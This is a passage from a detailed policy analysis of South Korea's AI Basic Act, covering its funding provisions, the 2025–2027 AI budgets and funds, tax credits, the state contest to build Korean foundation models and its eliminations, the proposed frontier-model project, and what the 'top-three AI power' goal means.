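Chae and nine colleagues from the ruling Democratic Party have proposed amending the special act before it takes effect. Building or greatly expanding a large AI data centre would require a new permit from the mayor, governor or district head, as well as the ordinary building permit. The local authority would have to show residents the plans, hear their opinions, consult the science minister and consider the effects on homes, schools and disaster safety. Chae's office says it does not oppose building quickly, but argues that the special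 act merely allows the government to set standards for consulting residents, so people in places like Yeongdeungpo have no guarantee of being consulted.

Cloud companies fear that the extra permit would undo much of what the special act achieved. One industry representative asked for clear rules on which centres would need the permit, how authorities would judge them and how long the review could take. A science ministry official expected the Assembly to examine the bill carefully because it would create a new regulatory power.

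The bill leaves the size threshold to a presidential decree. A high threshold would cover the huge centres planned for the provinces but might miss the smaller ones in Yeongdeungpo that prompted the complaint, while a low one would bring back delays for nearly everyone. It would be better to require consultation within the special act's existing procedure, with the same deadline as the other permits, and to apply stricter standards near homes and schools. Residents would then have a right to be heard, and a dispute in Seoul would not delay a developer with a suitable site in Haenam.

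## The money behind the provisions

The AI Basic Act authorises grants, courses, test sites and data centres but does not fund them. The money comes from the annual budget, state-backed finance, tax relief and companies, mostly under other laws.

### What Article 37 requires

According to ITIF's summary, Article 37 requires the government to secure funding for the AI industry. The government must look for ways to expand funding steadily and encourage companies to invest. The science minister may also recommend that public institutions support AI projects.

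The article sets no amount, share of the budget or deadline. It also doesn't appropriate money, because under the constitution the government proposes a budget each year and the Assembly votes on it. A government could probably halve its AI spending and still argue that it had looked for funds but couldn't find enough.

The Assembly chose not to create a dedicated AI fund, although Korean law allows it to do so by statute. The title of Article 37 in the Ministry of Science and ICT's contents list refers only to the "expansion of financial resources". The December 2025 amendment opened the existing fund of funds to AI startups but did not add a public fund for the Act as a whole.

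A fund with its own income would have protected AI programmes from budget cuts, but it would also have tied up money in a field where the best use of it can change within a year. Korea's annual budget has so far been generous, so AI programmes have lost little from the lack of a fund. Without one, they would be more exposed to cuts in a recession.

### Can Article 38 show whether the support works?

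Article 38 requires the government to conduct regular surveys and compile statistics. According to ITIF, the draft decree of September 2025 listed the subjects:

- the size of the industry and companies' revenues
- the supply of workers and the demand for them
- facilities
- technology trends and policies abroad
- flows of investment

These figures can show that the Korean AI industry has grown, but not that state support caused the growth. If AI companies' revenues rose by 30% in a year, some of the increase would come from demand abroad and some from companies that received no public money. To estimate the effect of a grant, the ministry would have to compare recipients with similar firms that applied and narrowly missed out on one. The draft list doesn't require that comparison because it covers the industry rather than the programmes.

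Article 39 lets the ministry delegate tasks to outside bodies, and the draft decree listed surveys and statistics among the tasks it could give to public institutions or associations. If the ministry chose an industry association, that association would be measuring the success of policies that benefit its own members.

The AI Action Plan, which Smart City Korea publishes in full, gave the science ministry until the end of June 2026 to survey the GPUs in the country. The ministry has until the end of the year to decide how to distribute the ones the state has obtained. If the ministry also published how heavily each programme uses its GPUs, outsiders could judge whether the next purchase was worth the money.

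### The budgets for 2025 to 2027

The government's headline figures have grown quickly, but the figure for 2027 covers different things from the earlier two.

| Year | Headline figure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.3 trillion won | AI programmes across the government | Budget for the year |
| 2026 | 10.1 trillion won | AI programmes across the government | Proposal of September 2025 |
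| 2027 | 21.3 trillion won | Semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centres | Proposal of September 2026 |

Much of the 2025 money was added partway through the year. The government's follow-up plan of April 2025 came with a supplementary budget proposal that included about 1.8 trillion won for AI, most of it for the first big GPU purchase. The year's AI budget of 3.3 trillion won probably includes that purchase, in which case one order of chips and servers would account for more than two-fifths of the total.

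In his budget speech of 4 November 2025, President Lee said that 7.5 trillion won of the 10.1 trillion won for 2026, about three-quarters, would go to skilled people and infrastructure, which build up the supply of AI. The remaining 2.6 trillion won would go to spreading the use of AI in industry, daily life and public services.

The government proposed this threefold increase three months after Lee took office and more than four months before the Act took effect, so the change of president explains the timing better than Article 37 does.

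Jun (2026), in *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*, reports that the 2027 proposal includes 21.3 trillion won for three "megaprojects": semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centres. That is 97.2% more than the same three fields received in 2026, which puts their 2026 budget at about 10.8 trillion won. This is close to the 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, but the two totals cover different programmes, so the increase does not show that the AI budget doubled. The megaprojects include money to expand chip production, and the support for them extends to power, water and industrial sites. The 10.1 trillion won included training and public services, some of which presumably fall outside the megaprojects.

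Only two items in the 2027 proposal are clearly about AI. The government planned to spend 2.6 trillion won on trials of physical AI and to supply 10,000 GPUs, along with data and workers, for a national foundation model. Another 62.8 trillion won was for "future growth engines", focused on seven strategic technologies, including quantum technology, fusion energy and small nuclear reactors. Some of that research will use AI, but counting all of the money as AI spending would be unreasonable.

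AI spending almost certainly rose in the 2027 proposal, but the megaproject total isn't enough to determine by how much. The budget ministry could resolve this by publishing a 2027 total that uses the 2026 definition.

### The Assembly's vote

The Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. The budget totals 825 trillion won, 13.3% more than the original 2026 budget, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026). Lawmakers added 4.1 trillion won, or half a percent, to the government's proposal. They probably left most of the megaproject money unchanged, although larger cuts and additions could have offset each other.

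State research spending will rise from 35.5 trillion won to 39.4 trillion won, according to a Taiwanese summary of Korean press coverage (吳, 2026, *韓國國會通過2027年科研預算 斥資千億推動國家級AI與半導體布局*). This total includes AI research as well as fields such as astronomy and drug development, so adding it to an AI budget would count some projects twice.

The same article reports a budget of 61.7 billion won for a national research centre for AI in science, up from 40 billion won in 2026. This appears to be the institute that the science ministry was required to set up by March 2026 under the AI Action Plan. Its budget is less than a twentieth of what the state spent on GPUs in 2025. Lawmakers also provided 500 million won to study whether Korea should have a national semiconductor institute.

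The science ministry has also made research money easier to spend by ending an 18-year-old requirement that large research projects undergo preliminary feasibility studies. Asia Business Daily's *One Year of Laying the Groundwork* reports that the time between proposing a project and receiving a budget fell from two years to five months. This is a big gain for AI because a two-year-old proposal may describe a problem that somebody has already solved. But ministries now start expensive projects with less scrutiny, so evaluating them afterwards is more important.

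### A new fund from chip taxes

The budget deal also created a Future Fund of 162.3 trillion won. The money comes from unexpectedly high tax revenue during the semiconductor boom, and the fund is supposed to support new sources of growth and regional development. The opposition People Power Party wanted to use the extra revenue to repay government debt instead.

The parties compromised on control of the fund. The Korea Times' *Rival parties reach agreement on $623.8 bil. budget for 2027* (2026) reports that the government may change up to 20% of the fund's spending without the Assembly's approval, down from the 30% in its original plan.

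The Future Fund comes closer to the steady funding in Article 37 than anything in the AI Basic Act, but it isn't reserved for AI, so AI projects will have to compete with other industries and with regional projects. It also depends on tax revenue from chip profits, which rise and fall sharply. A slump would reduce new tax revenue just as Korean chipmakers were cutting their own investment.

### Money outside the annual budget

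Announcements about AI often list grants, loans and private promises together, although they are worth very different amounts to the company that receives them. A company keeps all of a 1 billion won grant, but it has to repay a loan of the same size, so the subsidy in the loan is only the difference between its terms and what a bank would have offered.

| Item | Amount | Kind of money | Legal basis |
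|---|---|---|---|
| AI programmes, 2026 | 10.1 trillion won (proposal) | State spending | Annual budget |
| Three megaprojects, 2027 | 21.3 trillion won (proposal) | State spending | Annual budget |
| Future Fund | 162.3 trillion won for all purposes | Extra tax revenue | Legislation agreed with the 2027 budget |
| National Growth Fund | 150 trillion won over five years, about 30 trillion of it for AI | Loans and equity, half from private sources | Korea Development Bank Act |
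| Tax credits | No fixed total | Tax the state does not collect | Restriction of Special Taxation Act |
| Manufacturing AI | 20 trillion won by 2030 | Public and private investment combined | Government target |

The AI Basic Act is not the main legal basis for any of the large spending items, although ministries can cite its articles when they ask for money.

### The National Growth Fund

The government launched the National Growth Fund in December 2025 to finance AI, chips, batteries, biotechnology and other strategic industries. Half of its 150 trillion won is to come from a fund at the state-owned Korea Development Bank, which raises money by selling government-guaranteed bonds. Banks, pension funds and other private investors are to provide the other half.

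The plan reserves about 30 trillion won for AI, an average of 6 trillion won a year. The yearly amount looks similar in size to the AI budget, but the fund expects to get most of its money back. It can buy shares in companies, invest in other funds, help finance infrastructure and make low-interest loans. These tools suit a data centre with paying customers but are of little use for a public dataset or a university course, which will never earn enough to repay a lender.

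The government named the National AI Computing Center in Haenam as one of the fund's first seven candidate projects, but candidates have not necessarily received money. The 30 trillion won is also only a planned allocation, and the fund could fall short of it if private investors hold back or too few AI companies have projects worth financing.

The fund also has to decide how much risk to take. It will rarely lose money if it lends mainly to Samsung and SK, but those companies could have borrowed elsewhere. Its money will make more difference to young chip designers and AI developers, though it will also lose more on them. The government guarantees the bonds, so taxpayers bear part of the losses in either case.

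### Tax credits

In February 2025 the Assembly added AI to the "national strategic technologies" in the Restriction of Special Taxation Act. Companies working on a listed technology can subtract a share of their spending from their tax bill. At the time, the credit for research was 30% to 40% for large and mid-sized companies and 40% to 50% for small ones. For most listed technologies, the basic credit for investment in facilities was 15% for large and mid-sized companies and 25% for small ones.

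A large company that spends 100 billion won on qualifying AI research therefore saves at least 30 billion won in tax, without having to compete against other companies' projects. The April 2025 plan left the definition of qualifying research to lower-ranking regulations.

The tax credits are worth most to profitable companies. A startup that is losing money pays no corporate tax, so it can't use the credit that year, although it can carry it forward. The higher rates for small firms don't solve this problem. The tax relief therefore favours established companies, even though Article 17 of the AI Basic Act requires the government to consider small firms first.

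The AI Action Plan called for several more tax measures. The science ministry and the finance ministry had until the end of March 2026 to complete incentives for private investment in AI data centres. By the end of June, the science ministry had to propose benefits, including tax credits, for companies and individuals who share data for AI. It also has until March 2027 to phase in tax support for small firms that adopt Korean AI security products. All these measures require changes to tax rules, which the AI Basic Act can't make.

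Unlike a grant programme, a tax credit usually has no ceiling. Its cost depends on how much companies invest and how much of their ordinary software work they can claim as AI research. Forgone tax costs the state as much as spending the same amount, so the government should report the lost revenue next to the AI budget.

### The manufacturing target

The government wants 20 trillion won of public and private investment in manufacturing AI by 2030. EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (2026) reports that the science ministry expects this to generate more than 100 trillion won in economic value.

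Korea has good reasons to concentrate on factories. It has 1,220 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, more than any other country. Those robots already produce data, and their owners have engineers who know what goes wrong on a production line. The count doesn't show how many of the robots use AI, and most may not yet.

The investment target is less informative. It combines money the government controls with money it hopes companies will spend, and no company breaks the law by spending less. Hyundai might have put AI into its factories anyway, in which case the government would be counting an investment it did not cause. The expected return of five won for every won invested deserves even more caution, because "economic value" could mean extra profit, extra output or total sales.

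### How the spending compares with the United States and China

Comparing Korea's AI budget with the investment plans of an American technology company is misleading, because the Korean state buys GPUs that American developers buy for themselves or rent from a cloud company. It is fairer to compare equipment orders from all Korean buyers with investment by companies abroad.

The 260,000 GPUs in the Nvidia agreement would cost around 29 trillion won ($22 billion) over the years to 2030, at the nominal price the state obtained in 2025.

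In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for that year. Amazon forecast about $200 billion. The entire Korean order would cost roughly an eighth of Alphabet's forecast. Alphabet's figure also includes buildings and networks, so the gap in chip spending is somewhat smaller, but still very large.

Chinese companies spend less than the American giants but still far more than Korea. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That averages nearly $18 billion a year from one company, or about four-fifths of the cost of the whole Korean order.

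Korea compares much better on state-backed investment funds. China set up a national AI industry fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. The AI share of Korea's National Growth Fund is 30 trillion won, or about $22 billion, over five years, although half of the fund's money is supposed to come from private sources. China's total is far larger because it also has a chip fund of 344 billion yuan and many funds run by local governments. Still, 30 trillion won is a serious commitment for a country with less than a twentieth of China's population.

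## The state project to build Korean foundation models

The state provides some of the GPUs and data it pays for to a few companies competing to build a Korean foundation model. The science ministry opened this contest, the independent AI foundation model project, in June 2025. The ministry wants Korea to have its own large models and depend less on American and Chinese ones. The project is the government's most direct attempt to make Korea a top-three AI power.

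### How the contest works

Fifteen consortia applied, and on 4 August 2025 the ministry chose five. Their leaders were LG AI Research, the telecoms company SK Telecom, the cloud business of the internet company Naver, the startup Upstage, and NC AI, which belongs to a games company. The ministry supports the teams, evaluates their models at intervals and drops the weakest until two remain.

The final target is at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models from the previous six months, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. Because the target rises as foreign models improve, a team could meet it in January and miss it in July with the same model.

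GPUs were the most valuable part of the support. In the first phase, the ministry rented them from SK Telecom and Naver Cloud for LG, Upstage and NC AI, while the two suppliers used their own chips. The ministry also set aside about 10 billion won for datasets that all the teams could share, and about 2.8 billion won for each team to build its own. It offered to share the cost of hiring researchers from abroad, but only Upstage requested this help.

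By September 2026 the state had spent about 200 billion won on the project, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). That is modest for the government's flagship AI project.

### The first models

The five teams presented their first models at the end of 2025. A model's size is measured by its number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

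| Team | First model | Parameters | Result in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K1 | 519 billion | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE | 236 billion | Advanced |
| NC AI | VAETKI | About 112 billion | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open | About 102 billion | Advanced |
| Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X SEED (two models) | 8 billion and 32 billion | Eliminated |

The teams published the weights, so other developers can download the models and run them on their own computers under each model's licence.

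LG's K-EXAONE scored 32 in January 2026 on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles by combining the results of several difficult tests into one number. The best American models scored about 50 and the best Chinese open models about 42. K-EXAONE therefore fell far short of 95% of either score, with under two-thirds of the American one and about three-quarters of the Chinese one.

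The ministry announced the first eliminations on 15 January 2026. Benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities) counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' ratings for 25. LG came first in all three parts, with 33.6, 31.6 and 25 points. NC AI was eliminated because its total was too low, and Naver Cloud because the ministry decided that its model was not independent.

### What "independent" means

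Naver had used both the design and the trained weights of a vision encoder from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that a language model can process. The ministry's minimum condition was that a team had to train its own weights from scratch, although it could use published designs and code.

Naver replied that it had chosen the component for compatibility and had comparable technology of its own. It accepted the decision, however.

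Two of the surviving teams had faced similar accusations. The head of Sionic AI, another Korean startup, claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu, because some of the weights looked alike. He apologised after Upstage publicly showed its training records and intermediate versions of the model. Critics also pointed out that the design of SK Telecom's model resembled that of the Chinese DeepSeek models. This was acceptable under the ministry's rule because SK Telecom had trained the weights itself.

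The rule sensibly covers a model's weights and allows foreign designs. Almost every large model uses published ideas, so a ban on foreign designs would have disqualified almost every team. A rule about weights is also fairly easy to enforce, because a team that has trained its own model can show months of records.

But the rule is a better test of skill than of security of supply. Naver could run the Qwen encoder on its own servers indefinitely, and Alibaba could not switch it off. Naver had not shown, however, that it could build and improve that part without Alibaba. The rule also does not cover the American chips that all the teams depended on, which are much harder to replace than a vision encoder.

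The ministry had planned to drop only one team, so it held an extra call to fill the empty place. Naver Cloud and NC AI did not reapply. Motif Technologies, a startup with a small research staff, joined in February 2026 and so had less time than its rivals. They had all submitted their second models by mid-July, when 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차전 앞두고 막판 분주…'산업 활용성'에 총력* that Motif would finish by the end of the month.

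### The second round

The ministry announced the second result on 18 August 2026. Benchmarks, experts and users again counted for 40, 35 and 25 points. Two days later it released more detailed scores, which appear in 서 (2026), *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*:

| Test | Maximum | Average | Best score | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 | Motif |
| National Information Society Agency benchmark | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 | SK Telecom |
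| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 | LG |
| 49 heads of AI startups | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 | SK Telecom |
| Panel of 185 citizens | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 | LG |

The agency's benchmark covered seven subjects, including mathematics, safety and Korean. The experts judged each team's technology, its results and plans, and its likely contribution to the wider economy. They also checked whether each team met the minimum standard for independence. After the first round, people had asked for stricter checks on independence and more attention to practical use, so the ministry raised the related part of the score from 10 points to 15.

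LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and Motif was eliminated. Motif's elimination was surprising because its Motif 3 model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any Korean model, as 이 (2026) notes in *독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*. Upstage advanced without coming first in any of the five tests.

Vice science minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters that Motif had done worse than the others on usability, but that no single part of the evaluation had been decisive (정, 2026, *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*). The gap between first and fourth place was 4 points on the benchmarks, 2.4 in the expert scores and 5 in the user scores.

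The published numbers are consistent with both statements. Motif gained about three points over its rivals' average on the Artificial Analysis index, and a poor rating from users could cancel that gain. Ryu said the citizens' panel had not changed who advanced, so Motif probably lost its place because of the startup heads and the experts.

Some people suspected that Motif's high score came from tuning its model to well-known tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no sign of systematic memorisation, to investigate. The complaint did not affect the result, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

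Rewarding usability is reasonable, since a model that nobody wants to use will not help Korean industry. But the project's final target concerns performance, and the ministry dropped the team that was closest to reaching it. User ratings also tend to favour companies with enough staff to build a polished product around a model, and a small research company lacks that staff.

Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, and its 11.9 points out of 25 are about a quarter of that. If the ministry converted every score the same way, the three survivors averaged about 35 on the index. Even Motif's score was below the roughly 50 that the best American models had reached in January, and stronger foreign models had come out since. Artificial Analysis sometimes changes its tests, so comparisons over several months are rough. Still, none of the Korean models had reached 95% of the level of the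 best American models in August 2026.

### The third round

The three remaining teams each receive about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs. The ministry values six months' rental at about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won in total. Teams in earlier rounds had received different chips, as 한 (2026) explains in *'국가대표 AI' 3파전 돌입…정예팀에 B200 3천장 푼다*, which made it harder to judge their ability separately from their hardware.

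The round began in September 2026 and runs until the end of January 2027. The ministry plans to choose the final two in mid-February and support them until the end of 2027. In August it had expected to choose them by the end of 2026, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SK텔레콤·업스테이지 ‘통과’…모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026).

Officials have also given the teams reason to expect customers. The science ministry wants to use Korean models in government networks, chip factories and reviews of the research budget. A programme called AI for All will offer every citizen a free chatbot and AI agents based on Korean models. On 28 August the ministry chose three consortia to run it, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT. The 2027 budget proposal allocates 250 billion won to the programme, which officials said would be enough to serve 10 million users a day.

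### Bae's second track

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon had been saying since May 2026 that Korea should also attempt a frontier model, one that competes with the most capable in the world. On 20 July he proposed pursuing this as a second track alongside the existing project. He explained his reasoning at a press conference on his first year in office, ZDNet Korea reported.

The existing project was meant to produce models good enough for public services and industry. Bae now thought this goal might leave Korea exposed. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had shown that a very capable general model can find security holes in software without being designed to. Bae also feared that the United States might stop sharing its best models with allies. China was still publishing its models, but he thought it might stop once it had achieved its aims, if countries came to treat frontier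 AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons.

Bae estimated that a frontier model would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs. The chips alone would cost around 3.5 trillion won. At the time, each team in the existing project had between 500 and 750 of the older B200s. Bae doubted that the state should give a company so much money, and suggested that the state instead buy shares or set up a joint company to share the risk.

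On 27 August Bae called 2027 the year in which Korean AI had to prove itself. He said the country needed the groundwork for results that could compete with the top two if the world was to choose Korean models and services, according to 남 (2026) in *배경훈 부총리 "2027년까지 AI 승부 봐야"…세계 1·2위급 성과 목표*. That is much more ambitious than the government's slogan, which aims for third place. He did not name a test or score that would show whether Korea had succeeded.

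### The refusal to slow down

On 16 September, during an international debate about the pace of AI development, Bae said that Korea was not in a position to slow down. He saw a fundamental difference between a leading country that chooses to slow down and one that is still catching up. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, he said Korea would move faster but also more safely.

His argument makes sense for Korea's current models. They are weaker than models anyone can already use, so stopping work on them would do little to make the world safer. The argument is less convincing for the second track, because if Bae's plan succeeds, Korea would no longer be behind and its frontier models would bring the same dangers as American ones.

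### The frontier project since September

By late September there were rumours that the government would abandon the original project. The Electronic Times reported that Bae denied them on Facebook on 30 September. On 2 October, Ryu explained how the two programmes would run side by side.

| | Independent model project | Frontier project |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Three teams, then two from February 2027 | Open call, including companies outside the first project |
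| GPUs | About 1,000 B200s per team | About 10,000 of the Vera Rubin class |
| State money | About 120 billion won for the third round's GPUs | About 4.7 trillion won |
| Form of support | GPUs, data and other help | Investment in shares, matched by private money |
| Target | 95% of leading recent models | Close to the best Chinese open models, with details still to come |

Ryu thinks that spreading GPUs over several competing teams will never close the gap with the frontier. He also thinks competing on equal terms with the richest American companies is unrealistic, but that 5 trillion won of state money and a similar private sum could bring Korea close to the best Chinese models. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026) gives his answers in full. The Electronic Times described the aim as surpassing the open models of the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot AI, but Ryu's own wording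 was more cautious. He also called the 95% standard vague and said that experts were helping to define a more specific target.

The science ministry's budget proposal of September 2026 included 3.85 trillion won for the GPUs, 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) of high-quality data and 25 billion won to train specialists, a total of almost 4.7 trillion won. The GPUs would cost an average of 385 million won each, around three times what the state paid per GPU in 2025, but the new chips are much faster.

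Under the same proposal, the ministry would receive 9.42 trillion won for AI, which it described as 57% of the government's whole AI budget (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). That implies a total of about 16.5 trillion won. If the definition of the AI budget has not changed, total AI spending would rise by more than 60% from the 10.1 trillion won proposed for 2026, and the frontier project would account for most of the increase.

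### Who decided, and who will benefit?

During the Assembly's annual audit in October, opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha pressed Bae for records of who had decided to spend nearly 5 trillion won on the frontier project. Bae said that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office, but that some meetings had no minutes (서 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*).

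Park also worried that a company with 16 trillion won in capital, 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors, would effectively give whoever ran it a monopoly privilege. He asked whether the government would press companies to contribute. The project's size was unclear, because Ryu had spoken of private investment similar to the state's, which would make the total about 10 trillion won.

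Bae said the ministry first considered giving the frontier work to the two winners of the existing contest. 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* that the ministry switched to an open call and to buying shares because the jump from 1,000 GPUs to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism.

An open call is fairer to companies such as Motif and Naver but awkward for the three teams still in the contest, which entered expecting the winners to become Korea's leading model developers. The biggest prize is now in a separate competition, which the ministry planned to open in December, two months before choosing the contest's final two teams. Ryu said the ministry might give the contest's winners some advantage but would not let this distort how it allocates the money.

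The Assembly passed the budget on 2 December, which allowed the call to go ahead. Lawmakers cut the Future Fund's spending programmes for 2027 from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, according to 조 (2026), in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*. It is unclear whether the cut reduced funding for the frontier project, which was due to draw on this fund. The ministry hopes to choose the recipient as early as February 2027, after a financial review by the Korea Development Bank. Training is unlikely to start before spring, which leaves little time to meet Bae's target of results in 2027.

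### The legal basis

The independent model project does not depend on the AI Basic Act. The ministry chose the five teams more than five months before the Act took effect, using ordinary budget money and a public call for proposals. It runs the project with the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, which works under an older law on the information and communications industry. Article 13 now provides another legal basis for supporting this kind of research, but the Act does not require the government to build a model and has no provisions on eliminations or the 95% target.

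The frontier project needed a new law separate from the AI Basic Act. The bill that sets up the Future Fund allows the state to invest in companies as well as give grants and loans. The Assembly passed it on the same day as the budget (Edaily, *2027년도 예산안 국회 통과*, 2026).

### Does Korea need its own models?

Bae argues for a Korean model mainly on security grounds. A country that relies on foreign AI for its hospitals, factories and government could lose access because of a decision in Washington or Beijing, and it might have to send sensitive data abroad. With its own model, Korea could run its essential services whatever other governments did.

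A domestic model would also help Korean companies negotiate with American suppliers, even if it isn't the best in the world. Companies may still prefer an American model, but its supplier can't charge as much or impose such strict conditions when customers have a decent substitute.

The argument from language is weaker, because leading foreign models already write fluent Korean and a developer can improve an open model's knowledge of Korea without building one from scratch. Still, Korean developers have good reasons to care about Korean law, history and everyday speech, which foreign companies may neglect.

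Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition lawmaker and former software entrepreneur who introduced one of the early AI bills, thinks the government is putting too much into general-purpose models. He told The Asia Business Daily (2026) in July that Korea has too little talent and capital to compete with the United States and China in the same field. He would rather Korea use foreign and open models to build specialised services in manufacturing, healthcare and culture, where it has good data and experience.

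Ahn compares this with the history of personal computers. Korea never developed its own DOS or Windows, but Korean companies used those systems to create a popular word processor, antivirus software and the internet portals Naver and Daum. He objects to concentrating the nation's resources on model development, but he doesn't want to give it up altogether, since he agrees that Korea must keep the core skills.

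The comparison with Windows is sound economics, but it assumes that foreign companies will keep selling. Microsoft wanted as many customers as possible, and Washington had little reason to keep Windows from an ally. Governments may withhold frontier AI even from allies if they come to see it as a weapon. Open models considerably reduce the risk of Korea being cut off, because nobody can take back weights that a Korean company has already downloaded. But those weights would slowly become outdated if China stopped publishing new ones, and Korea would then need people who know how to train a replacement.

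That is a good case for the original project. For about 200 billion won, it has given several companies experience training large models, and Motif's score shows that a small team can do impressive work. Bae said in August that the aim was an ecosystem of competing companies rather than one national model (mt.co.kr's *Bae Kyung-hoon on South Korea's 'Top 3' AI Status*).

The frontier project is harder to justify. It would cost more than twenty times as much and concentrate the money on far fewer companies, and it aims to build a model about as good as free ones from China. If it succeeds, Korea will gain skills and insurance, but no abilities that it couldn't have had otherwise. The insurance may still be worth the money, but Ahn is right that the same money could pay for a great deal of AI in factories and hospitals. In the September proposal, the science ministry wanted to spend 5.6 trillion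 won on top-tier models and technology and only 1.9 trillion won on services and use.

The government could limit the risk by investing the 4.7 trillion won in stages. Before each payment, independent testers could compare the Korean model with the best Chinese model available for download. If the gap had not narrowed, the state could move the GPUs to other developers and to the services Ahn has in mind.

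## What "top-three AI power" means and how Korea ranks

Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon wants the frontier project to produce models that compete with the best in the world, but the "top-three" slogan only requires Korea to rank third. How much money the goal needs, and whether Korea has already reached it, depend on which standard he means.

### From Yoon's committee to Lee's campaign

President Yoon Suk Yeol launched the National AI Committee on 26 September 2024. At its first meeting, the committee resolved to make Korea one of the top three AI powers by 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. The government planned to pass the AI Basic Act by the end of the year, build a computing centre for 2 trillion won and increase the country's GPU capacity fifteenfold. Companies said they were willing to invest 65 trillion won over four years.

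These are all inputs. The newspaper's account of the briefing includes no ranking or score that could show in 2027 whether Korea had succeeded.

Lee Jae-myung kept the goal and made it his first pledge in the 2025 presidential campaign. When Lee nominated him, Bae suggested that the country first define what being in the top three means, Asia Business Daily reported. Bae has since used the phrase in at least three ways.

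### Three readings of one phrase

The Korean phrase, *AI 3-dae gangguk*, literally means "three great AI powers", so it can describe either a place in a ranking or a small group of equals.

The goal is easiest to meet if it means third place in a ranking, however far Korea is behind the leaders. On 25 August 2026, Bae told the Cabinet that Korea had secured a position among the top three. The next day he wrote that the country still had "a long way to go" and needed better models, mt.co.kr reported. He gave no deadline, and under this definition he didn't need one because, by his account, Korea had already met the goal.

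In June 2025, Bae had called for a more demanding goal, saying Korea had to reach third place, "close behind the first and second", within two to three years, or between mid-2027 and mid-2028. He warned that even in third place, Korea would still be very far behind the United States and China.

In the most ambitious version of the goal, Korea would roughly match the leaders. Science and ICT Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said at a press conference marking his first 50 days in office that the goal meant "reaching a level similar to the top two powers". He rejected a future in which the United States and China hold 90% to 95% of the AI market and Korea settles for the rest. The press conference almost certainly took place in September 2025, since Bae took office on 17 July and Bizhankook's *Minister of Science and ICT Bae Kyung-hoon* dates it to "the 12th" without giving the month.

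Bae estimated that Korea had been about 1.3 years behind the United States in 2023 and wanted to cut the gap to half a year by 2030. He also raised the GPU target from 50,000 to 200,000 by the same year. He said the old target covered only 30% of what universities and smaller firms needed and left out large companies.

The government can choose whichever definition of "top-three AI power" fits its purpose. In August 2026 it announced that Korea had met the easiest definition, and in September it asked for 4.7 trillion won for a frontier model, which makes sense only under a harder one. Both positions are defensible, but voters can't hold a minister to a goal that has been reached under one definition and barely started under another.

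### Stanford's count of notable models

The best-known evidence that Korea ranks third comes from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The report's chapter *Research and Development* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each.

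The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand, based on advances in the state of the art, historical significance or many citations. Stanford warns that the list is not complete. A model counts toward a country's total if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so an international project can count for more than one country.

Below the top two, the numbers are so small that one company can change the order. Four of the five Korean models came from LG AI Research. Without them, Korea would have tied with Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain. Digital Today reported that the science ministry had announced Korea's rise from fourth place to third. But Korea had shared fourth place the previous year with Canada, Israel and Saudi Arabia, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline*. Each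 had one model, behind France with three.

The ministry thought that Stanford had missed some Korean models and asked it to check. On 23 April 2026 the ministry announced that the count would rise to eight, including one model from each of the five original teams in the state's contest. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* lists the eight models. One is from Naver Cloud, which the ministry had dropped from the contest in January because its model was not independent, so "notable" and "independent" are different tests.

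Stanford HAI has also raised its American count to 59 and its Chinese count to 35 on the report's website. The ministry was right to point out omissions, but if a country's count depends partly on whether its government asks for a review, small differences between countries mean little.

### One set of figures, three results

The table uses Stanford's original counts and approximate populations to help judge how good a result five notable models is for Korea.

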